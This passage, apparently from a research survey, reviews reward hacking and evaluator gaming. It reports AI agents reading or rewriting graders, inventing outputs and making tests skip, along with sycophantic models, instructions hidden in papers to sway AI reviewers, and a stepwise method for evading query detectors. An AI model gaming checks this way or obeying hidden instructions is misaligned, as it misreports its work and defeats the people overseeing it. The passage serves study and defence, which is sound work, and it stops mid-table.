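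A better judge did not solve the problem of incomplete rubrics. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the policy learned to write long answers that mentioned as much as possible. The panel preferred these answers to the original policy's on 86% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1, but factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out.

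Here the judge applied its criteria mostly as written, so this counts as gaming only if the evaluator's purpose is to identify good answers rather than to apply the rubric. The evidence for lower quality also comes from language models, which may have their own length biases. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted known biases in the reward. One judge scored each response normally, and another added 0.5 if the response had a certain feature: particular words, a particular layout, a blessing, or praise for itself. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on two sets of questions. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. They suspect that in the other two runs the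 policy rarely produced the rewarded feature, which would fit the idea of exposure.

The policy exploited a feature sooner when that feature was more strongly associated with good answers early in training. Words and blessings were about as common in good responses as in bad ones, and the policy exploited them by step 116. Self-praise was more common in bad responses, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it on both sets of questions. Rewarding answers for being good also reinforces whatever other features they happen to have, so a feature of bad answers has to overcome a disadvantage. This finding rests on six runs of one model, without a comparison to how often the policy produced each feature at the start.

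Once exploitation began, how fast it spread seemed to depend on how easily the model could produce the feature. When simply asked, Qwen3-4B produced the required layout 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time. The layout was the only exploit that spread slowly, and a larger bonus did not speed it up.

### Agents that can inspect or change the test

An agent that can open files can find an exploit without relying on chance. It may read the grading program and work out what it will accept, or even rewrite the program. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents do this. The benchmark does no training and gives no rewards, so it tests habits the models already have, and it gives them more access than the policies above had.

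Thaman gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. When OpenAI's o3 was supposed to search a 50-megabyte log, it found a file of precomputed answers that wasn't mentioned in the instructions and copied them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that would check its work, found that the program checked only for a model file and three numbers, and supplied an empty file and invented numbers.

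The share of runs with such an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and was 11.8% for o3. It was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning. The gap between the two DeepSeek models is consistent with reinforcement learning teaching models to look for shortcuts, but their later training also differed in other ways.

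Every model took shortcuts more often on harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts available. The rate rose from zero to 1.8% and 1.2% for the two Claude models, although increases that small could be chance, and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. Shortcuts were likewise more common in the training runs on hard mathematics where honest success was harder to achieve.

Most exploits depended on access the agents did not need. When Thaman removed the extra files, protected the grading programs and verified each step, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly stayed at about 83%.

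## What deployed systems and their operators have recorded

Experimenters choose their own target and budget, and operators rarely close their accounts. Cases from deployed systems are messier, and they become public only when someone has a reason to describe them. That person may be the attacker, a rival, a journalist or the company under attack.

### Filters for email and phishing

Pearce and Landers (2019) showed that copying a deployed evaluator can help an attacker get past it. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, they published code for attacking the email filter sold by the security company Proofpoint. The filter wrote each email's score in its header, the technical information that travels with a message. Spammers normally learn at most whether a message arrived, but anyone who could read these headers could also see the score.

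Pearce and Landers collected emails that a filter had scored, trained a copy of the filter on them, and used the copy to find which words raised or lowered the score. MITRE, a US research organization that catalogues attacks on AI systems, lists "calculation" and "asset" among the words that helped and "unsub" among those that hurt. According to AVID (2023), a database of flaws in AI systems, the researchers then wrote malicious emails that the live filter failed to detect.

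NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) records the flaw in versions of the product up to September 2019, but gives neither the number of emails needed to make the copy nor a success rate. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. Such ratings are meant to measure the direct damage a flaw does, and this flaw leaked only a number. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* classes the case as an exercise, so the case shows that the attack was possible but not that criminals used it.

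Criminals may not need elaborate methods to evade a detector. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined phishing pages that a security company's image-based detector had trouble with. The pages' makers had used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping the logo of the company they were imitating. The paper argues that researchers concentrate too much on attacks that require gradients, when real attackers use whatever works with the least effort. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that research often assumes attackers have access to information they seldom have in practice.

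Both studies predate cheap AI agents that can run a search for an attacker who doesn't understand how it works. When searches are as cheap as the one against Jev, attackers' past habits are a weaker guide to what they will do next. Nor are the studies evidence that black-box attacks are rare, because blurring a logo until the page gets through is a black-box attack in which a person does the search.

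### Instructions hidden in papers

Some authors who expect an AI reviewer have hidden instructions for it in their papers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported in *Positive review only* that it had found such instructions in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before formal review. The authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were one to three sentences long and told AI tools to give a positive review or to leave out any negatives. White text or a tiny font hid them from human readers.

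These authors had no access to the reviewing model and no feedback from it, and each had one submission. It is unknown whether any of them got a better review. At least one said their paper would be withdrawn from a conference.

Another author defended the hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, rejects this defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' own interests. A trap only has to produce a harmless sign that a machine read the paper, so it doesn't need to ask for praise.

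In 2026, ICML's organizers checked whether reviewers were using language models by hiding instructions in the papers they sent out. Any language model that followed the instructions would include particular phrases in its review. These phrases appeared in nearly 800 reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models, and the organizers rejected about 500 papers that these reviewers had submitted.

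This is better evidence that hidden text can still influence real reviews than the 17 preprints are. But a model that inserts an odd phrase when asked might still refuse to praise a bad paper, because only the phrase looks harmless. The organizers also couldn't count the models that ignored the instruction, so the success rate is unknown.

Hidden instructions are unusually easy to find, because a text search for a phrase such as "positive review" is enough. An abstract reworded to game an AI reviewer, as in the experiments of Li, Zhang and colleagues, contains no such phrase. The published cases may therefore come mostly from careless authors.

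### Choosing which model to submit

A developer can improve its leaderboard position by choosing which scores to publish, without altering any answer to suit the judge. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard's organizers let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. The paper identifies 27 private versions that Meta tested in the lead-up to Llama 4's release.

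Chatbot Arena is only partly an automated evaluator because its judges are people, but picking the best of many noisy scores gives an advantage on any evaluator. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models and got scores about 17 points apart. If the noise is normally distributed, the expected gap between two such scores is 1.13 standard deviations, which suggests a standard deviation of about 15 points. The best of 27 scores would then be, on average, about two standard deviations, or 30 points, above the mean, even if all 27 versions were equally good. This noise estimate is weak because it relies on a single pair, and the scores of versions that really differ would spread further apart.

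Meta's case also involved a real difference between versions. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that first appeared on the leaderboard, in second place, was an experimental one the company had tuned for conversation. When the organizers later added the version that anyone could download, it entered at about 32nd. Voters may well have preferred the first version's answers, so the error was less in the score than in treating it as a measure of the model Meta had released.

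Private testing gives a company feedback as well as letting it choose which score to publish. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's comparison data, while 83 models with public weights together received about 30%. When they trained a model on a mix containing 70% leaderboard data, its win rate on Arena-Hard, which is judged by a language model, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain could come from better answers to the kinds of questions visitors ask.

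Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. The organizers disputed some of the paper's figures and its claim of unfairness, arguing that any company could ask for private tests and that each company chose how many versions to submit. That argument addresses fairness, but a company that submits 27 versions still has a statistical advantage over one that submits a single version.

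### Campaigns to copy chatbots

The largest operations on record were attempts to copy chatbots through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely distill their own models, but most forbid rivals to do so. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

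| Company accused | Exchanges | What the requests sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, tactful replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

The companies bought access through resellers, because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to that model.

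Google reported a smaller campaign of over 100,000 requests against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In September 2026, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint warning. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the agencies' claims that the companies switched automatically to another access route when a provider blocked them and tested whether providers had changed a model's answers to spoil the copying. A trap like Dai and Dong's, which plants false leads in the answers, would have to withstand such tests.

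OpenAI faced a different method in July 2026. Its models reason before they answer, and the company keeps that reasoning hidden. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, the operators of a distillation campaign copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write it out in plain text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators did not break the company's encryption.

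OpenAI traced the earliest activity to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts of this type from 4,000 users, an average of four each. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation. In Anthropic's case the average was roughly 700 exchanges per account, though over a longer period. An operator who limits each account separately would find it hard to stop a campaign that needs only four prompts from each.

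The goal of all these campaigns was to gain capabilities, not to build a copy that shares Claude's mistakes. Even a successful campaign therefore wouldn't show that the same methods can copy an evaluator closely enough to game it. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of success. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes the student worse.

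The campaigns show that a determined organization can obtain far more queries than it needs to copy an evaluator. Sun and colleagues copied LLM judges with at most about 2,000 queries. That would take three accounts at 700 queries each, or 500 accounts at four each, and the campaigns had far more accounts than that. Anthropic recognized its attackers partly because variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times, whereas 2,000 requests to grade answers would look much like an ordinary customer testing a product.

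However, this only works for an evaluator that the attacker can query through many accounts. Thousands of developer accounts don't help an attacker read the scores of a filter that a social network runs privately and doesn't sell.

DeepSeek's grading requests come closest to copying an evaluator. Anthropic says the requests made Claude act as a reward model for DeepSeek's training, but doesn't say how many of the 150,000 exchanges were grading requests. DeepSeek was apparently trying to improve its model, not to fool Claude. Still, a policy trained on Claude's grades might learn to exploit Claude's grading errors, and would then get undeserved marks wherever Claude was the judge. No one seems to have tested whether this has happened.

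### What the countermeasures achieved

By autumn, both companies were reporting success. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, cites early evidence that harvested data fell by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a more specific claim that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The two ranges are equivalent, so the claim probably concerns Claude's reasoning rather than everything distillers collect.

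One of the measures ties a model's reasoning to an account. Anthropic's newer models return their reasoning to developers in encrypted form, and according to Anthropic's help pages, the model can reread it only for the account that created it or a linked one. This makes it harder for distillers to move their transcripts to a new account after a ban.

A company can measure the reduction only for distillers it recognizes. Suppose that distillers collect 100 units of data, 80 of them through accounts the company recognizes, and that the company cuts the flow to those accounts by 95%. It would report a 95% reduction, but distillers would still collect 4 units through the known accounts and 20 through the unknown ones. The true reduction would be 76%, or less if some distillers had moved to unknown accounts.

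Anthropic's classifiers also affect legitimate customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. That could still block nearly a thousand of every million harmless requests, and Anthropic may charge for them even though the customer receives no answer.

OpenAI followed in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an internal test in which attackers tried to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The service now drops a model's earlier reasoning if a user edits the messages that came before it, and uses classifiers to check for reasoning hidden in the commands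 a model sends to other software. O'Shei objects that customers also need to see the reasoning, since it is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong.

Preventing a model's reasoning from leaking may not stop others from copying its capability. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually test a defence right after the copy has trained on the stolen answers, whereas a real competitor would continue with reinforcement learning. When Javaheri and colleagues added this step, some defences that had looked effective failed. Data that is easy to get from current services improved the copy's reasoning as much as the full hidden reasoning did.

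OpenAI's own experiment suggests the opposite. According to O'Shei, models trained on exact reasoning did better than models trained on summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning was light and the tasks were coding and defensive security, so both results may be right. If more reinforcement learning closes the gap, a 99% cut in leaked reasoning would mostly raise the competitor's computing costs.

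An operator of an evaluator can use only part of this defence. OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the reasoning and still sell the answer, but a judge or filter's answer is its verdict, which someone has to receive. The operator can hide explanations and scores, as Proofpoint could have done with its headers, but Krishna and colleagues found that a copied text classifier agreed with the original almost as closely when scores were hidden. Linking accounts that behave alike would still help, if a campaign of 2,000 queries is large enough to notice.

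### Developers on their own training runs

When a policy games its evaluator in training, the developer is harmed and is also the only one who sees it happen. DeepSeek-AI said it kept neural reward models out of R1's reasoning training because of reward hacking, and because retraining a reward model takes extra computing and complicates the process. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, it included helpfulness rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, having found that longer exposure to them could lead to reward hacking.

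On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and approved of bad ideas, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

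OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. Measuring whether users like a model can't reveal that it pleases them too much. OpenAI's explanation is a judgement it made afterwards, and the company did not publish a comparison run without the new reward.

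Programming offers clearer cases because a developer can usually check whether the code works. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes a reasoning model that OpenAI was training on coding tasks. The model learned to make a program exit before all the tests had run, and to raise an error that made the test software skip a test. Both tricks worked across the training tasks and became common before the researchers repaired the tests. A second model helped find the tricks by reading the first model's written reasoning, which often included an explicit statement of its plan.

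Anthropic has reported similar behavior in released models. In the system card, or safety document, published with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it described the model writing code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. Three months later, it reported in the Claude 4 system card that the new models did this about two-thirds less often on average. Anthropic designed those tests, but Thaman's independent benchmark also detected no exploits by two later Claude models on its standard tasks.

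These accounts support the result from controlled training runs that a policy can find an evaluator's errors from rewards alone. They provide little evidence of how often this happens, because developers don't have to report runs they stopped or repaired.

### Who reports, and what nobody notices

Companies say that they select the cases they publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes its examples as the most notable and novel activity the company had found, not as typical misuse. Readers can use such a collection to establish that a method exists, but not to estimate how common it is or how much an average attacker spends on it.

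Anthropic and OpenAI also made the attributions themselves. Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence from internet addresses, shared infrastructure and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI linked a core cluster of the July activity to people working for Moonshot but, as Johnson notes, published no technical evidence. It told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons.

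Just Security regards a disclosure by OpenAI to a US congressional committee as supporting Anthropic's account of DeepSeek. The two companies see different traffic, so their agreement is some evidence for their accusations, as is the agencies' warning. But both companies compete with those they accuse, and Anthropic argues for export controls on chips in its February account. In reply to the agencies, China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no factual or legal basis.

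The traffic is real even if it is uncertain who was behind it. But counting the accounts in a campaign also requires judging which ones belong together, and OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity it had seen was related.

Unnoticed successes are the largest gap in the record. Two published cases could represent only two successes if operators notice and publish every one, or 400 if they notice one in ten and publish one in twenty of those. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organizations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Detection has presumably improved since, but the absence of reports from such organizations is not evidence that nobody attacked them.

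The gap also skews the records toward crude attacks, which are easier to notice. The phishing study has this weakness because its sample was limited to pages that the security company had picked out in some way. It would have missed any page good enough to pass as genuine.

An operator can estimate how often its evaluator wrongly accepts an input by checking a random sample of accepted inputs with a slower, stricter test. If a sample of 3,000 accepted messages contains none that should have been rejected, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand accepted messages are bad. A filter that accepts ten million messages a day could still be letting through up to 10,000 bad ones daily. Random checks can therefore rule out widespread gaming with a few thousand samples, but they will usually miss a careful attacker who needs only one message to get through.

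## Tests of defences

Operators who cannot rely on detecting attacks can try to make them harder or less rewarding. Some defences withhold information that an attacker's search needs, as Anthropic does by encrypting Claude's reasoning. Others remove the evaluator errors that a search would find. An operator who trains a policy can also limit how far training optimises the policy for the reward.

### Withholding scores, queries and the judge's identity

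Hiding scores means a direct search needs far more queries, as Ilyas and colleagues showed in experiments on images. It barely hinders copying the evaluator, though, and gives no protection against text the attacker developed elsewhere.

A rate limit determines how long a search takes. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, noted that Google's image service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. At that rate, the median label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues, which uses 2.7 million queries, takes 25 hours. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, it would take over seven years from one account, or 27 days from a hundred accounts. But BITE, the attack that edits an answer's style, makes only 25 submissions per answer, and few customers would accept a limit low enough to stop it.

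Attackers who don't know which model is judging have to design the attack for a model they guess. Keeping the judge secret helps its operator less when models share the same errors. Secrecy would have helped with Omni-Judge, which resisted most strings found on models from other families, but hardly at all with Qwen3-30B, which accepted strings found on models from any family.

The same is true of choosing a judge at random for each submission. With five judges, a text that fools only one passes 20% of the time, while a text that fools all five always passes. Random choice also makes an attacker's search noisier, because a change in score may come from the change of judge.

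### Detecting a search from its queries

An attacker who searches by querying the target usually submits many slight variations of one input. Chen and colleagues built a detector for this pattern. It stores each account's recent queries, and a small neural network converts every image into 256 numbers so that similar-looking images get similar numbers. If a new image is too close, on average, to the 50 most similar stored images, the operator closes the account. They set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of a stream of ordinary images.

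The detector caught two standard attacks about as early as it could. It needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, so it cannot detect an attack before the 51st query. The Boundary Attack took about 14,700 queries and triggered 288 detections, while an attack that estimates gradients from labels averaged 325,200 queries and 6,377 detections. Both attacks triggered about one detection every 51 queries.

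Chen and colleagues then tried to evade their own detector by disguising each query, for example by rotating or brightening the image. The best disguise came from a network trained to alter images heavily without changing their category. Attacks using it succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections on average, so each success would use up about 97 accounts.

An attacker who knew exactly when the detector was about to act could carry out the attack with one account by waiting each time for the stored queries to expire. If the operator keeps queries for 100 hours, the 97 waits required would take over a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can replace the old ones by submitting random images. That takes about 970,000 queries, which would cost about $1,500 at Google's prices and take only nine hours at its rate limit.

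Separate histories for each account favour an attacker with many accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) presents a detector that compares each query with those from all accounts and rejects any that is too similar. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, confirmed that six standard attacks never succeeded against it. They then used the detector's own rejections as feedback:

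1. Submit altered versions of an image and note which ones the service rejects as too similar.
2. Use binary search to find the smallest alteration that usually avoids rejection.
3. Run the ordinary attack with alterations of about that size, and replace any query that the detector still rejects.

The table shows how four of the adapted attacks performed against Blacklight, with the average number of queries per success in brackets. NES and HopSkipJump had to produce a particular wrong category, while the other two could produce any wrong category.

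| Attack | Feedback | Before adapting | After, on small pictures | After, on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 0% | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 0% | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
| Square | Scores | 0% | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
| SurFree | Labels | 0% | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) |

Without any detector, NES needs about 900 queries on the small images, so a defence that had seemed to stop it completely raised that number by only about 70%. Getting past the detectors added between less than $1 and about $18 to the cost per image, depending on the attack. Making Blacklight stricter raised its false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary images, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

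Hiding scores as well gave some extra protection on ImageNet, where HopSkipJump, which sees only labels, did much worse than the score-based NES. But SurFree, another label-only attack, succeeded on 93% of the pictures. The score and label attacks also measured the size of a change differently, so their results are not directly comparable.

Newer attacks did not need to adapt to evade the account-based detector of Chen and colleagues. SurFree needed 146 queries and three accounts, including a test to work out how the detector operated. An attack that needs only 25 submissions would finish before this detector had enough history to act.

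The results for text are preliminary. Blacklight cut the success rate of a word-replacement attack on a text classifier from 100% to 0%, but an adapted attack raised it to 78%. The adapted attack changed a fifth of the words on average, which might ruin a sales pitch or an abstract.

Chen and colleagues tested their detector against attacks designed to evade it, and *Blacklight* tested the same kind of evasion. Neither test included an attacker who learns from rejections. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes more generally that defences tested on fixed attacks look stronger than they are.

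Chen and colleagues suggest that operators hide rejections by delaying each ban, so that the attacker can't tell which query caused it. Operators could also answer suspicious queries at random, but Feng and colleagues point out that a random answer may give the attacker the wrong verdict they wanted.

According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), similarity detectors can also catch some attempts to copy a model, because those attempts submit very similar queries too. The detectors would probably miss the method Sun and colleagues used to copy LLM judges, because it favours questions unlike the earlier ones. They also can't detect transfer attacks.

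### Retraining on what a search finds

Removing an error from an evaluator protects against every attack that relies on it, but the errors are hard to find. Master-RM was retrained on a kind of failure that was already known. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, blocking one known exploit only briefly delayed the next. Bukharin and colleagues designed Adv-RM to find errors that nobody has yet identified.

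Adv-RM uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that writes bad responses with high scores. For a prompt x and a response y, the policy's reward is

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), provided that R₁(x, y) > T(x).

R₁ is the score from the target reward model, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, and T(x) is the average score that the target gives ordinary responses to the prompt. Responses that score below that average receive much less reward. The constant λ, which the researchers set between 8 and 12, makes a low score from the second model count for more than a high one from the target. Without this weighting, the policy could write good responses that the target scores slightly higher. In a synthetic test, giving the two scores equal weight cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

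The researchers attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of a standard benchmark. An attack counted as successful if the target preferred the adversarial response to another response but a judge preferred the other one. For comparison, the researchers also tested two other methods, replacing words with synonyms and training a policy on the target's score for too long.

| Target | Synonyms, human judges | Long training, human judges | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge |
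|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 20% | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13% | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Skywork gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to responses without punctuation. These different weaknesses are consistent with the weak transfer between the targets, although Adv-RM also selects for responses that do not transfer.

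As a judge, Llama 405B confirmed far fewer of the successful attacks on Llama-Nemotron than people did. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that adversarial responses can fool language-model judges too. Here the judge and the target belong to the same model family, so they may share the error, but the experiment cannot rule out other explanations.

To repair a reward model, the researchers paired each adversarial response with an ordinary one, labelled the ordinary one as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. They then retrained the reward model from scratch and repeated the search for adversarial responses. After two rounds, the search no longer worked. Adding more pairs made the trained policies worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses were too similar.

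The researchers tested the repair on reward models with 8 billion parameters. Policies trained on the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary ones. In a synthetic test with a gold reward model, the best quality reached during training rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality did not fall afterwards. An operator who can tell when to stop training therefore gains less from the repair. The repair also triples computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

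Accuracy on RewardBench, a fixed test of reward models, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. An operator who relied on that test would not have noticed that the repaired model was much harder to exploit.

Adv-RM labels its new training pairs without human input. Human judges failed to confirm about a fifth of the successes against the two Nemotron models, so a reward model trained on such pairs without checking them would learn some doubtful preferences. The method also misses any bad response that both reward models overrate.

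### Rules, reasoning and direct verdicts

Huang and colleagues asked whether some types of verifier are harder to exploit. Their rule-based verifiers rarely accepted a wrong answer, but they recognized only 78% of the correct answers on the hardest mathematics dataset and fewer than 60% on general science questions. The share of correct answers they recognized also fell as the models under test became stronger.

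Model-based verifiers recognize more correct answers than rule-based ones. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before it decides, while a discriminative one gives only the verdict. Fine-tuning a generative verifier made it more accurate but easier to exploit. Among correct answers that the rules had rejected, the share it recognized rose from 49% to 62%. But about 450 iterations into training a policy against this verifier, the policy's reward suddenly rose above GPT-4o's assessment of its answers, because the policy had learned to submit a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish.

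The rules did not prevent this, because in this design an answer passes if either the rules or the model accepts it. The system therefore accepts every wrong answer that either of them accepts. If both had to accept, the only wrong answers to pass would be those that both accept, but the system would also reject every correct answer that either of them rejects.

Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of deceptive answer on a range of verifiers. The table shows how often three of them worked.

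| Verifier | Type | Misleading opening | Empty symbols | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their fine-tuned judge, 1.5B | Generative | 35.0% | 29.5% | 10.6% |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | Generative | 22.1% | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Generative, not specialized | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| xVerify-3B | Discriminative | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Researchers who trained a policy with xVerify-3B found that its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. They recommend discriminative verifiers because an attacker can steer the text that a generative verifier writes before its verdict, and because training a model only to separate correct answers from incorrect ones may teach it to ignore superficial features.

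Their first reason is doubtful. When Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B reply only YES or NO, it accepted most near-empty answers. In this study, the same model reasoned before giving its verdict and accepted hardly any of the deceptive answers. The prompts and questions differed, so this does not prove that reasoning helps, but asking for a direct verdict is clearly not enough to make a verifier safe. xVerify was also trained on different data from the other verifiers, which may explain its robustness better than its type does.

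### Averaging several reward models

An operator can train several reward models and average their scores, hoping that an error in one will not appear in the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) studied such ensembles. According to Bukharin et al., this early work shows that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it.

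Shared errors explain why. If the errors of any two reward models have a correlation of ρ, averaging n models reduces the typical error to

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

of its original size. With ρ = 0.5, five models leave 77% of the error, and no number of models leaves less than 71%. Reward models usually start from the same pretrained language model and learn from the same human preferences, so a feature that misleads one is likely to mislead the rest. A policy trained on the average is then rewarded for exactly those features.

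Some ensembles also subtract a penalty when their members disagree. In a synthetic test by Bukharin and colleagues, the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and response quality was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for adversarial ones. The penalty therefore helps against adversarial responses but adds noise to the scores of ordinary ones, and it misses any error the members share.

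### Training for the worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the assumption that the proxy reward has a correlation of r with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. If both rewards have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on that behaviour, then

true reward = r × proxy reward + √(1 − r²) × Z,

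where Z is an unknown part that is uncorrelated with the proxy. In the worst case, Z is lowest exactly where training has moved the policy. The method maximizes the improvement in true reward that remains even then:

r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²).

Here m is the new policy's average proxy reward. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. In the simplest case, where each output y has probability Q(y) under the base policy and P(y) under the new one, χ² equals Σ P(y)²/Q(y) − 1.

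Suppose r = 0.4 and the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. Any such policy has a χ² of at least 1, and the formula guarantees an improvement only if χ² is below 1.19. The policy therefore has little room for changes that do not raise the proxy.

This measure closes the loophole that Kwa and colleagues found in the KL divergence, because it increases rather than decreases as exploits become rarer and more extreme. √χ² is about 316 for the milder exploit in the earlier table and 10,000 for the more extreme one.

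The guarantee requires the right value of r, which nobody can measure without the true reward. It also fails if the new policy does things the base policy never does, because the correlation does not cover them. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case result.

The method was tested on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control, a simple game and a language model. It had better worst-case results than the alternatives, including an ensemble in the language-model test, as expected of a method that trains for the worst case. On the true reward, it was only competitive with the others.

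### Auditing the reward model's internal signals

A reward model may compute information about a response that its final score does not reflect. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, use that information to check whether a high score is deserved. One policy, the Hacker, searches for responses that the reward model overrates. Meanwhile a small network, the Auditor, learns to recognize them from the numbers that the reward model computes just before its score. A second policy then trains on the reward

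R × A^γ,

where R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine, and γ sets how severe the correction is.

On 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits with similarly high scores, the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 and 0.21 respectively. With γ = 2, a typical genuine response would keep a reward of about 0.72 and a typical exploit about 0.04.

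The table compares training methods for one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when a user disagrees.

| Training method | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Programs that gamed the tests |
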